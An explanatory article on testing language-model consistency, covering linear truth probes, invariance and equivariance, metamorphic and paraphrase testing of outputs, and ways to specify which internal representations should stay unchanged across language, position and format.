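# Using internal concept probes to test whether a model treats a concept consistently

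## Invariance, internal representations and probes

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. People who rely on such a model usually want it to treat a fact or an idea the same way however a user phrases it. Testers can check for this in the model's answers or in the numbers the network computes while producing them. To read those numbers, they mostly use a probe, a small classifier trained to detect one concept, such as truth.

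Take the statement "The city of Paris is in France". It might reach a model in any of these versions:

- reworded, as "Paris is a French city";
- in French, as "La ville de Paris se trouve en France";
- word for word, but on the fortieth page of a long contract;
- word for word, but after a conversation in which the model has been playing a pirate who has never heard of France.

The statement is true in all four versions. If a model answers "true" to the original, it should answer "true" to the rewording, and if a pattern in its internal activations marks the original as true, the same pattern should appear for the rewording. The verdict should also stay the same in French, though the word for it may become "vrai". The wording is unchanged on page forty, so the sentence's position should not affect the verdict.

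The pirate is a harder case. A model playing a pirate may well deny that France exists, and that change in output is acceptable because the user asked for the character. A tester might still want the model to keep the same internal representation that the statement is true. Whether a model has such a representation is an empirical question, and the pirate's answers alone will not settle it.

### Invariance and equivariance

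An invariance property is a requirement that some stated quantity stay the same when the input changes in a stated way. The change to the input is the transformation. (Software testers have a broader term, metamorphic relation, for any rule that links a change in the input to the change, or lack of change, that they expect in the output.)

Other transformations ought to alter the result, and in a way that one can predict. Put "not" into the Paris statement and the label should go from true to false. The name for this is equivariance. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, gave both ideas a common definition for computer vision. Let φ be the function that turns an input x into a list of numbers, and g a transformation of the input. Then φ is equivariant with g if there is a map M such that, for every x,

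φ(gx) ≈ M φ(x).

Invariance is the special case in which M leaves the representation unchanged. One of their examples is an older method that describes a picture by the directions of the edges in each small patch. When the picture is flipped left to right, the entries of the description change places in a fixed pattern, so the mirror image's description can be worked out from the original's without seeing the mirror image. For a truth score that is positive for true statements and negative for false ones, the simplest M for negation would be multiplication by −1, which would turn a score of 2 for the Paris statement into −2.

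The same M has to work for every input, and it has to be simple. Without the simplicity requirement, the definition would rule out almost nothing, because whenever φ loses no information about x, some M can recover x from φ(x), apply g, and compute φ of the result. Lenc and Vedaldi also allow only part of the representation to stay fixed, and this partial form is the one that matters for language. Only the part that carries truth needs to stay fixed. The rest ought to keep some trace of French when the input is a French sentence, or the model could hardly reply in French.

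### Tokens, layers and activations

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes as the standard architecture for them. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics" (Millière, 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*). The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3).

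At every layer each token position has one vector, and the layer changes that vector by adding to it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) puts the update in one line:

new vector = old vector + attention contribution + feed-forward contribution.

Attention brings in information from earlier positions, with a weight for each. The feed-forward part works on one position at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token, and it generates a reply by repeating this process.

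The vectors in between are the model's activations, which many researchers also call representations. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) uses the two words interchangeably. In one of Meta's Llama models, such a vector may consist of 4,096 numbers. A concept may correspond to a direction, which is a particular weighted combination of many of these numbers, and a single number need not mean anything a person could name.

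An eight-token statement in a 40-layer model gives 320 vectors, and a tester has to decide which to read. The final token is a common choice because it is the only position with access to the whole prompt, as *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) points out. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) read the vector at the full stop, in layer 15 of a 13-billion-parameter Llama model. When they read the last word instead, the vectors sometimes grouped by word, so that statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) averages the vectors over all positions and repeats the measurement at every layer.

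In the Paris example, the vector at the full stop draws on all the text before it through attention, so it will generally differ between page one and page forty even though the sentence is identical. Requiring the activations themselves to stay the same would therefore be too strict. A tester should require only that the probe's output stay the same.

### The linear probe

A probe starts from a labelled dataset. Marks and Tegmark built one from the template "The city of [city] is in [country]", with some countries right and others wrong, and labelled each statement true or false. The tester runs every statement through the model, whose own weights stay frozen, and saves one activation vector h per statement, always from the same layer and position. The probe then computes a score,

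s = w·h + b.

Here w is a list of weights the same length as h, and b is a single number. To compute w·h, we multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. To train the probe, testers choose w and b so that true statements tend to score above a threshold, usually zero, and false ones below it. Many testers then apply the logistic function, which converts the score to a number between 0 and 1, with a score of zero becoming 0.5.

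For example, suppose the vectors have two numbers instead of 4,096, with w = (1, −1) and b = −0.5, and the Paris statement has the activation (3, 2). The score is 3 − 2 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is above zero, so the probe labels the statement true.

Logistic regression finds w by searching for the weights that make the training labels as probable as possible. The difference-of-means method instead subtracts the average activation of the false statements from the average activation of the true ones. Marks and Tegmark found the two methods about equally accurate, but difference-of-means gave directions with more influence on the model's outputs. They explain that logistic regression tilts the direction to avoid interference from other features that overlap with truth.

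A probe's data need as much care as its fitting. De Sousa Ribeiro, Leote and Leite (2025), in *On the Performance of Concept Probing*, describe the usual practice as a training set with equal numbers of examples for each label and a separate test set of fresh examples. They also observe that the dataset defines the concept. A probe for truth learns whatever separates the examples labelled true from those labelled false, which could be mere association between "Paris" and "France". One partial remedy, used in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, is to include hard negatives, which are inputs that resemble the positive examples but lack the concept.

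If Paris appears in both the training and test statements, the probe may pass by memorising Paris, so it is safer to keep whole cities out of the training set. Even when a probe does well on cities it wasn't trained on, the result supports only a limited conclusion. Bau Lab's *Tutorial*, from a university course on interpretability, explains that high accuracy means a simple linear formula can extract the information, but doesn't show whether the model uses it.

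### Accuracy, AUROC and cosine similarity

Accuracy is the share of statements the probe labels correctly. If it labels 90 of 100 held-out statements correctly, its accuracy is 0.9. With equal numbers of true and false statements, random guessing would give about 0.5.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a probe ranks examples, independent of any threshold. *Classification*, a lesson in Google's machine-learning course, defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose two true statements score 3 and 1, and two false ones score 2 and −1. The true statement scores higher in three of the four true–false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 means chance, and 0 means every false statement outscores every true one. A probe with an AUROC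 of 0 still separates the two groups completely, and swapping its labels would raise its AUROC to 1.

Having both measures is useful because accuracy can change when AUROC does not. Subtracting 4 from all four scores in the example keeps their order, so the AUROC is still 0.75. But every score is now below zero, so the probe classifies everything as false and accuracy drops from 0.75 to 0.5. A translation that moved all activations by the same amount could have this effect.

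Cosine similarity compares two vectors by the angle between them. It is their dot product, as in w·h above, divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. For (1, 0) and (1, 1), it is about 0.71. It needs no labels or training, which makes it a tempting way to check whether an activation has moved.

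Cosine similarity can also mislead, because the version of a statement that moves furthest from the original may not be the one whose probe label changes. The Paris statement has the activation (3, 2). If its French version has the activation (1, 0) and its role-play version (3, 3), their cosines with the original are 0.83 and 0.98, so by this measure the French version has moved much further. But the French version's score is 1 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, the same as the original's, while the role-play version scores 3 − 3 − 0.5 = −0.5, and the probe now labels it false.

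Testers also use cosine similarity to compare the directions of two probes. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama model, Marks and Tegmark found that statements of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" separated into true and false along opposite directions (a cosine near −1). A probe trained on one set would therefore label most true statements in the other set as false, and most false ones as true. In the 70-billion-parameter model, both sets separated along a common direction.

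### Why look inside

Using internal probes takes more work than asking the model whether Paris is in France. One reason to use them is that the same output can come from different internal states.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull, one found by an open-ended evolutionary search and the other produced by ordinary training. Their internal representations look nothing alike. In the trained network, information about a single concept is split into disconnected pieces, and the network uses different pieces in different contexts. A language model that stored "is in France" this way might pass every test in the contexts tried and still fail in a new one. Kumar and colleagues hypothesize that large models have this problem, but their evidence comes from networks that each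 draw one image.

A network without nonlinear steps can have different internal representations and still produce the same outputs. Suppose its hidden vector is W₁x and its output is W₂W₁x. Replacing W₁ with AW₁ and W₂ with W₂A⁻¹, for any invertible matrix A, changes the hidden vector to AW₁x but leaves the output the same for every x. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) reports that a linear decoder trained on the original hidden vectors degrades quickly as such a network drifts among equivalent solutions. A tester therefore cannot infer stable internals from stable outputs, or a fault from a change in the internals alone.

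In both of those cases the networks differ. A consistency test holds the network fixed and changes the input, and the more relevant evidence for this comes from models that take images as well as text. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) altered pictures and recorded both the answers and the activations of a two-billion-parameter model. When they shifted or cropped a picture, the activations kept a cosine similarity of about 0.99 with those for the original. Printing misleading text such as "Answer is X" on the picture lowered the similarity to 0.866, yet only 19.2% of answers changed. These two figures are only loosely comparable, because the similarity was measured with open-ended prompts and the answer changes with multiple-choice ones, under which the activations just before the answer moved less. Some change in the activations is also appropriate,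 since the picture now has words on it.

The other reason to examine a model's internal representations is that they can contain a concept the model doesn't express in its output. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) put about 1,700 factual questions to three open models with seven to nine billion parameters. They ranked right and wrong answers to each question in two ways, by the model's output probabilities and by a linear classifier on its activations, and counted how often a right answer ranked above a wrong one, much as AUROC does. The classifier did better for all three models, by a relative 40% on average, though the gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

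The classifier was trained on about 2,000 labelled questions, while the output probabilities were used without any such training, so this difference may explain part of the gap. The experiment also didn't test models that were playing a role. A model playing the pirate might deny the Paris statement while its activations still mark it as true, or the activations might change along with the answer.

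## Testing invariance from outputs alone

A tester can check consistency from outputs alone by sending a model two versions of an input and comparing the replies. This requires no probe or access to activations, so it also works on commercial models that outsiders can only query. Software engineers already had a method for such comparisons, called metamorphic testing, which Tsong Yueh Chen and colleagues introduced in 1998 for programs whose correct output the tester doesn't know.

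### The oracle problem

An ordinary software test compares a program's output with the right answer. The source of that answer, such as a table of known values or a person who labels examples, is called an oracle. The oracle problem arises when no oracle exists or using one is impractical. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a survey of 93 studies, that this problem is severe for language models. Nobody has labelled all the millions of statements that users may ask about, and a request for a summary has many acceptable answers.

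Metamorphic testing avoids the problem by comparing outputs with one another. Suppose a tester has a program that computes sines but no table of correct values to check it against. She knows from trigonometry that sin(x) = sin(π − x) for every x, so she runs the program on 1 and on π − 1, which is about 2.1416. If it returns 0.8415 both times, within rounding error, it passes. If it returns 0.8415 and 0.9093, at least one is wrong, though she can't yet tell which.

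Every correct sine program satisfies the equation, so a violation reveals a fault. But satisfying it does not prove that a program is correct, because a program that always returned twice the correct sine would also pass for every x.

### From sines to paraphrases

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write a metamorphic relation as an implication. For two inputs x₁ and x₂ and a program f, it is

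Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂)).

The input relation Rᵢ describes how the two inputs are connected, and the output relation Rₒ describes what should then be true of the outputs. A violation occurs when Rᵢ holds but Rₒ doesn't.

| | Sine program | Language model judging statements |
|---|---|---|
| Original input | 1 | "The city of Paris is in France" |
| Changed input | π − 1 | "Paris is a French city" |
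| Input relation | x₂ = π − x₁ | x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁ |
| Output relation | equal, up to rounding | same label |
| Example of a violation | 0.8415 and 0.9093 | "true" and "false" |

The instruction to the model ("Answer true or false") has to stay the same for both inputs, or the tester won't know which change caused the violation.

Cho and colleagues give a real case from GPT-4. The task was to decide whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it, or does neither. GPT-4 answered "neutral" to the original and "entailment" to a paraphrase, which is a violation whichever answer is right. (The right one was "neutral". The hypothesis was about a man performing, and for all the premise said he could have been playing at home.)

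Other relations require the output to change, just as equivariance requires a truth score to change under negation. Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations for language tasks from 44 papers. Most require equivalent outputs, and the next largest group requires different ones. A few specify the direction of the change. For example, replacing a full stop with an exclamation mark should strengthen a review's sentiment.

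### CheckList and ParaRel

Two earlier projects shaped how researchers apply these ideas to language. Ribeiro and colleagues published CheckList in 2020. It has three types of behavioural test, which Atta-Duncan (2026) lists in *Same Quantity, Different Answer* as minimum-functionality, invariance and directional-expectation tests. For a program that rates the sentiment of airline reviews, they might look like this:

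- Minimum functionality: the program must label "I loved this flight" positive. The tester supplies the right answer, but only for very simple cases.
- Invariance: changing "my flight to Chicago" to "my flight to Dallas" must leave the label alone.
- Directional expectation: adding "The food was awful" must not make the score more positive.

The invariance and directional tests are metamorphic relations under another name, and they need no labels.

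ParaRel (Elazar et al., 2021) tests whether a model gives the same answer when a query is reworded. Each fact is queried with several differently worded sentences that contain a gap, such as "Paris is the capital of ___". Consistency is the share of pairs of wordings that get the same answer. If a model answers "France" to three of four wordings and "Europe" to the other, three of the six pairs agree, and its consistency is 0.5. The score ignores whether answers are correct, so a model that answered "Spain" all four times would score 1. The language models of the time were substantially inconsistent.

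### What output tests have found

Cho and colleagues built LLMORPH, a tool that implements 36 of their 191 relations. They ran it on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, using inputs from four benchmarks that cover reading comprehension, inference, sentiment, and identifying how two entities in a text are related. They ran over 561,000 executions, each comparing an original input with one or more changed versions. On average, 18% violated the relation. GPT-4 had the lowest rate, at 14%.

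Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *LLMORPH*, show that a small change in spacing can change a model's answer. They gave GPT-4o a sentence explaining that glaciers form in an area called a cirque, and asked which features glaciers themselves form. The model correctly replied "unknown", but replied "cirque" after the tool inserted some stray spaces.

The rate varied much more by relation than by model, from 0% to 80%. The 80% came from a relation in which swapping two entities should reverse the relationship given in the answer. For example, if the answer for Charles I and Charles II is "father", the answer for Charles II and Charles I should be "son".

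Testing one pair of inputs shows little about how a model handles a question across many wordings. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1-mini to write several paraphrases of each of about 2,800 questions from two factual and two mathematical benchmarks, then gave every version to 13 models. The models chose the most probable token at each step so that their answers would not vary by chance. A grader then marked each answer correct or incorrect, or, on the factual benchmarks, possibly "not attempted".

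They report two rates. The mismatch rate is the share of questions for which the verdict on the original wording differs from the most common verdict across all the wordings. The conflict rate, which they call non-determinism, is the share of questions that received at least two different verdicts. The Qwen 3 model with 0.6 billion parameters had the highest rates, with 23.3% mismatch and 47.6% conflict, and the 1.7-billion-parameter version came close. GPT-4.1's rates were much lower but still well above zero.

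| Benchmark | GPT-4.1: accuracy on original | Mismatch | Conflict | Qwen 3 1.7B: accuracy on original | Mismatch | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (facts) | 38.3% | 13.9% | 29.7% | 1.1% | 21.8% | 47.2% |
| TruthfulQA (facts) | 76.3% | 9.1% | 21.0% | 16.9% | 23.1% | 39.2% |
| GSM8K (maths) | 94.0% | 3.1% | 15.1% | 83.1% | 11.4% | 31.7% |
| MATH-500 (maths) | 94.4% | 4.9% | 7.7% | 80.7% | 11.9% | 21.5% |

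Average accuracy doesn't show most of this inconsistency. On TruthfulQA, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model's verdict changed on 23% of the questions, but the gains and losses cancelled out, so it scored 16.9% both on the original wordings and by majority verdict.

However, the same model got only about 1% of SimpleQA right, so nearly all of its conflicts there must be between giving a wrong answer and giving none, and few can involve losing a right answer. Faghih and colleagues also found that larger models, and models that reason at length before answering, were more consistent, so the strongest models of late 2026 probably have lower conflict rates than any in the table.

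A paraphrase always leaves some doubt about whether the meaning stayed the same. Atta-Duncan avoided that doubt by changing only how quantities were written. He generated 3,600 arithmetic word problems with exact answers and rewrote many of them, turning 0.5 into 1/2, 8230 into 8.23 × 10³, 25% into 0.25, 12 into "twelve" or 2 m into 200 cm. Five open-weight systems (two of them the same model stored at different precisions) solved 96.9% to 99.6% of the problems in their original form, but they solved every version of a problem only 84.8% to 98.1% of the time.

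Mistral Small 4 scored lowest, with 69.9% on problems with converted units. When a prompt asked for the total length in metres of 11 boards of 330 centimetres each, it answered "3630 meters". Of its 301 errors on such problems, 265 were off by an exact power of ten, as expected if the model multiplied but skipped the conversion. But 253 of those 265 came from two problem templates, so the fault may be narrower than one would infer from the average.

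Jawandhia, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Representation Robustness in Large Language Models for Geometry*, made larger changes. They wrote each of 158 school geometry problems in three notations: Euclidean (sides and angles described in words), coordinates, and vectors. Most of the 11 models did best on the Euclidean versions, and the widest gap was 14 percentage points, for Claude Haiku 4.5 (60% on Euclidean versions, 46% on vectors). However, versions with the same answer aren't necessarily equally hard. Finding the area of a right triangle takes one multiplication in Euclidean form, but the vector form requires a cross product and then its magnitude, so a lower score on vectors may simply reflect the extra steps.

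The researchers then had six of the models rewrite coordinate and vector problems in Euclidean form before solving them. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on vectors rose from 45% to 97%, which they take as evidence that notation had been the obstacle. But its accuracy on the Euclidean versions, which needed no rewriting, rose from 58% to 95%. Something besides notation must therefore have been lowering the original scores, possibly the strict answer format or the lack of a second step in which to work.

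### False alarms

A violation shows a fault only if the relation holds for that input. Relations for the sine function hold for every input, but those for text may not. Cho and colleagues examined more than 900 violations in text tasks by hand and judged 62% to be real faults. The share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task.

The most common cause was a transformation that changed too much or too little. For example, one relation misspells a word and requires the answer to stay the same, but it turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into a question about the "apitpul" of Chile. Whether a change is harmless can also depend on the type of output. Zheng and colleagues use "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent" as a pair that should get the same label, which is reasonable if the labels are positive, neutral and negative. But if the output is a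 score, a more positive adjective may rightly raise it, as Cho and colleagues point out about "great" and "superb".

Testers who use paraphrases therefore screen them. Faghih and colleagues discarded any paraphrase that shared 80% or more of its words with the original. They then asked GPT-4.1-mini whether each remaining paraphrase asked for exactly the same information as the original, and used another model to check that the two implied each other. When people checked about 1,250 of the remaining pairs, agreement was between 92% and 98%, depending on the benchmark.

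A model's approval alone would have been weak evidence. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) planted one change of meaning in each of 80 passages, such as "roughly 1.5 percent" becoming "exactly 1.5 percent", and asked four models whether the meaning had survived. He then had the rest of each passage reworded, but left the altered sentence alone, and asked again. The models' rate of wrong approvals rose by 23 to 60 percentage points. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrongly approved 12 of 73 passages the first time and 60 of 77 the second. Adding a short checklist to the prompt, covering things like negation, frequency and certainty, reduced wrong approvals by 24 to 76 points, but Kaliutau did not test whether it also made the models reject good paraphrases.

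Even a few bad paraphrases can matter when each question has several. If 4% were faulty and every question had five, about 18% of questions would have at least one (1 − 0.96⁵ ≈ 0.18), which is within the range of GPT-4.1's conflict rates. But a faulty paraphrase won't always change the answer, and Faghih and colleagues reached the same conclusions after stricter screening with several judges, so bad paraphrases probably don't explain most of their result. They also affect the mismatch rate less than the conflict rate, because one bad paraphrase rarely changes a majority.

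Scoring is another source of false alarms. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates that varied the wording of the instructions and the answer format. On the multiple-choice benchmark ARC-Challenge, they first scored Gemma 2 by which option it assigned the highest probability. Its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When they instead had another model compare Gemma's replies with the correct answer, the standard deviation fell to 0.005.

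They conclude that sensitivity to prompts is largely an artefact of scoring. Their human check supports this for average accuracy but not for individual questions. Human graders found that answers were correct under some templates and wrong under others for 27% of 300 sampled questions. For Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge, where average accuracy hardly changed, the figure was 14%.

Atta-Duncan ran into a similar problem with scientific notation. His first scoring program accepted 1.494e4 but not 1.494 × 10⁴, although the prompt asked only for a "number". By that standard GPT-OSS-20B got 1.7% of the scientific-notation problems right. Once he allowed the ordinary way of writing such numbers, it got 98.8%.

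Some violations are unrelated to the transformation. One of the relations in LLMORPH reruns the input unchanged, and it failed 10% of the time, compared with 17% for paraphrasing. The two figures cover different mixes of tasks, so one can't be subtracted from the other, but a good part of the 17% may be ordinary randomness. Cho and colleagues re-ran all the violations nine more times. Only 28% recurred in every run, and 38% appeared in five or fewer of the ten runs. A tester can estimate this noise just by sending each original input twice.

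### Errors that stay the same

A model that calls the Paris statement false in every wording passes the paraphrase test, just as the doubled sine passes its test. Cho and colleagues measured how often this happens by comparing LLMORPH's verdicts with the benchmarks' labels. In about 27% of executions, the relation held even though the model's answer to the original input was wrong. In another 10%, the answer was wrong and the relation failed, so the relations flagged only about a quarter of the wrong answers. In a further 11%, the relation failed even though the original answer was right. Checking only the original answers against their labels would have missed those cases.

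Jawandhia and colleagues measure consistent errors directly. Their "consistency" is the share of problems for which a model gives the same answer in all three notations. Their "invariance" is narrower than the usual sense of the word, because all three answers must also be correct. Subtracting invariance from consistency leaves the problems for which the model gave the same wrong answer three times:

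consistency − invariance = share of problems with the same wrong answer throughout.

The difference is 35.4 percentage points for GPT-5.2 (81.6% − 46.2%) and 12.0 points for GPT-OSS-20B (78.5% − 66.5%). Without an answer key, the two models look about equally good.

The measure is sound, but the reported numbers should be read with caution. Consistency can never be lower than invariance, since three correct answers to one problem must agree, yet consistency was lower for five of the six models in the experiment with rewritten problems. The scoring may have counted 3/2 and 1.5 as correct but different answers. In the original experiment, the strict format may also have caused some of GPT-5.2's correct answers to be marked wrong.

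Consistent errors are rarer on tasks where models make fewer errors overall. In Atta-Duncan's easy arithmetic, models gave the same wrong answer to every version of at most 0.3% of the problems.

Output tests can also make a poor model look more stable than it is. In *Reasoning Capabilities and Invariability of Large Language Models*, Raganato, Peñaloza and colleagues (2025) put 108 simple logic questions to 24 models in four versions. Most models scored close to a baseline of 51%, and the authors concluded that the models' behaviour was generally invariant across the versions. They based this on McNemar's test, which compares the number of questions a model gets right only in one version with the number it gets right only in another. A model that got 20 questions right only in the first version and 20 others right only in the second would show no significant difference, despite changing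 its answer on 40 of the 108 questions.

Even so, agreement across wordings carries some information about correctness. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, tested how well this agreement separates right answers from wrong ones across 16 models and six benchmarks. The average AUROC was 0.841 on arithmetic word problems but only 0.547, close to chance, on high-school statistics. They got better results on all six benchmarks by comparing a model's answers to the original question with its answers to the same question preceded by an irrelevant sentence, though the average AUROC on statistics was still only 0.597.

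On easy problems, disagreement between answers can be almost useless as a warning of error. Atta-Duncan asked for answers to 120 problems in three notations each and flagged every case where the three answers did not all agree. The answer he would have used was wrong in one of the 122 flagged cases and correct in the other 121.

Output tests also can't detect when a model reaches the same correct answer in different ways, as some image networks do when they keep the same label for different reasons.

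## Stating what should stay the same inside the model

An internal test needs a rule for which part of a model's activations should stay the same when wording, language or position changes. Requiring all the activations to stay the same would be too strict, because the model also has to represent the input's language, position and format.

### Why the activations should differ

Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, looked for a representation of language in seven models with about 1 to 27 billion parameters. The method uses activations from pairs of translated sentences to find an axis that separates the two languages, then pushes the model's activations along that axis while it writes. In a two-billion-parameter Qwen model that was writing English, a push at layer 18 made 99.4% of the characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a push of the same size in a random direction. The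 model's output language therefore depends on its activations along this axis.

Position leaves a trace too. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) splits each activation into four parts:

activation = overall mean + position part + context part + remainder.

The position part is the average activation at that position across many texts, minus the overall mean. The full stop after "France" therefore has a different position part on page one than on page forty.

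Question format matters because a multiple-choice question calls for a letter and an open question calls for a word. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025) examined the parts of Llama 3.1 that most influenced its answers. In those parts, the activations for multiple-choice questions about opposites were much closer to those for multiple-choice questions about categories than to those for open questions about opposites.

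### Conceptual invariance

Opiełka and colleagues give a formal definition of what should stay the same. Let C be a concept, X the set of all inputs that express it, and T a group of transformations that preserve its meaning, such as changes of language or format. A network f satisfies conceptual invariance if, for every x in X,

f(t(x)) = f(x) for all t in T.

For the Paris example, x is the English statement, t is translation into French, and f has to give the same result for the statement and its translation. Here f has to be some part of the activation, or something computed from it.

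For f, the researchers summed the outputs of the three attention heads (parallel units within a layer's attention step) that best grouped prompts by concept. Prompts about the same concept had an average similarity of 0.8 across languages and 0.7 between open and multiple-choice questions. Even this representation, which was selected for its invariance, met the definition only approximately, so a practical test needs a tolerance.

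They found no such representation for "next" and "previous", although the 70-billion-parameter model correctly answered 98% of questions like "what comes after Monday?" They looked only for linear representations, so the model may have a nonlinear one.

As with output tests, an f that gives the same result for every input would pass, so a tester has to add hard negatives, such as "Paris is in Japan", for which the readout must differ.

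### Four requirements

The definition also leaves open what to compare. There are at least four reasonable choices.

| Requirement | What the tester does | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Same readout | Trains one probe on English statements and applies it to both languages | The Paris statement gets the same label in both |
| Same direction | Trains one probe on English and another on French | The two probes' weights point the same way |
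| Same arrangement | Subtracts each language's average activation | Each French statement lands where its English version does |
| Interchangeable effect | Puts the French activation into the English run | The model still judges the statement true |

Equal activations would satisfy all four, but a model can satisfy any one of them without equal activations.

The subtraction in "same arrangement" removes the shared shift, the movement that a transformation causes in all items, and leaves item-specific drift. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025) computes a shift of this kind by averaging each language's activations over translated texts and subtracting the average over all languages. The texts have the same content, so the difference should mostly reflect language. *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations* (2022) reported that languages occupy similar regions of activation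 space once each is centred on its own average. Shifting activations from one language's average to another's made the model predict words in the other language.

A made-up example shows that one requirement can be met when another is not. It uses the same two-number activations and probe as before, with w = (1, −1) and b = −0.5. Each row after the first is a possible effect of changing the input.

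| Version | "Paris is in France" | "Paris is in Japan" | Scores | True minus false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | (3, 2) | (2, 3) | 0.5 and −1.5 | (1, −1) |
| French | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.5 and −1.5 | (1, −1) |
| Role-play | (3, 3) | (2, 4) | −0.5 and −2.5 | (1, −1) |
| Stretched | (5, 4) | (0, 1) | 0.5 and −1.5 | (5, 3) |
| Rotated | (−2, 3) | (−3, 2) | −5.5 and −5.5 | (1, 1) |

The last column is the direction that a difference-of-means probe would learn from that row alone.

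**Keeping the same arrangement keeps the same direction, but not necessarily the same readout.** In the French row, both activations have moved by (−2, −2). The probe subtracts the second number from the first, so the shift cancels out and the scores stay the same. In the role-play row, both have moved by (0, 1). The arrangement and the direction are intact, but both scores have dropped by 1 and the probe now labels both statements false. A shared shift leaves the readout unchanged only if it is at right angles to w. Moving the probe's threshold would correct the labels, but then the tester would no longer be using a fixed probe.

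The direction can also stay the same while the arrangement of statements changes. It is only one line in a space of thousands of dimensions, so statements about Lyon and Marseille could swap positions along other lines without affecting it.

The stretched row has exactly the same scores as the English row, but a probe trained on it would have a cosine of only 0.24 with the English probe. Plain cosine is also an incomplete guide to how similarly probes behave in real models. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained truth probes on several kinds of statement in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and tested each probe on the other kinds. The plain cosine between two probes' directions explained 56% of the variation in how well a probe transferred, while a cosine weighted by how much the activations vary along each direction explained 98%.

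The weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements, so its success is less surprising. Plain cosine also counts differences between the probes along directions where the activations barely vary, and those differences hardly affect any score.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained one probe on bare statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." and another on the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the two probes' directions were almost at right angles, but the first probe got sharply worse at ranking the second set of statements only at certain layers. A tester who required the directions to match would report a failure at every layer where their cosine was low, including some where the first probe still worked on the second set.

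**Arrangement up to rotation.** In the rotated row, the two activations are as far apart as in English, but the original probe gives them the same score. Some popular measures of arrangement would not detect the rotation. For instance, *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) notes that centred kernel alignment (CKA) does not change under rotation.

Retraining a probe for each version and comparing the accuracies would also miss it. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, point out that shifts and rotations don't affect the accuracy of a retrained linear decoder with an intercept and a standard penalty on large weights. They also prove that if two sets of activations nearly coincide after the best rotation, the best linear readouts from them will be similar on average. But the readouts can be similar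 even when the activations don't nearly coincide. "Same arrangement" therefore implies "same direction" only if the tester compares the activations without rotating them first.

Suppose the later layers of the model use only the first number of each activation. The English (3, 2) and the role-play (3, 3) then have the same effect on the output, although the probe labels one true and the other false. The English and the French (1, 0) get the same probe score but have different effects. So requiring the same probe score doesn't guarantee the same effect on the output, or vice versa.

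A test of interchangeable effect also has to say which aspect of the output should stay the same. A French activation may carry the language as well as the concept, so the model may answer "vrai". In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) show that language and concept can transfer separately. They gave Llama 2 a prompt to translate "lemon" from French to Chinese, and replaced the activation at the last position with one from a prompt translating "book" from German to Italian. When they did this at early layers, the model still produced "lemon" in Chinese. In a narrow band of middle layers it produced "lemon" in Italian, and at later layers it produced "book" in Italian.

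They then averaged the activations for "book" over prompts in several languages and replaced the activations for "lemon" with the average. The model wrote "book" in Chinese, and averaging improved its translations. If each language had its own version of the concept, the average should have been an unusable mixture. This is good evidence that the activations for single words are interchangeable across languages in translation prompts, but it doesn't show that the same holds for the truth of a whole statement.

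Other experiments also found differences between what can be read from a model's internals and what affects its output. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) report in *Causality ≠ Invariance* that the attention heads that represent concepts most independently of format are mostly not the ones that drive the answers. Rahbar (2026) found in *The Score Is Not the Structure* that a grammar probe transferred worse between more distant languages, while steering with the same directions showed no reliable trend with distance.

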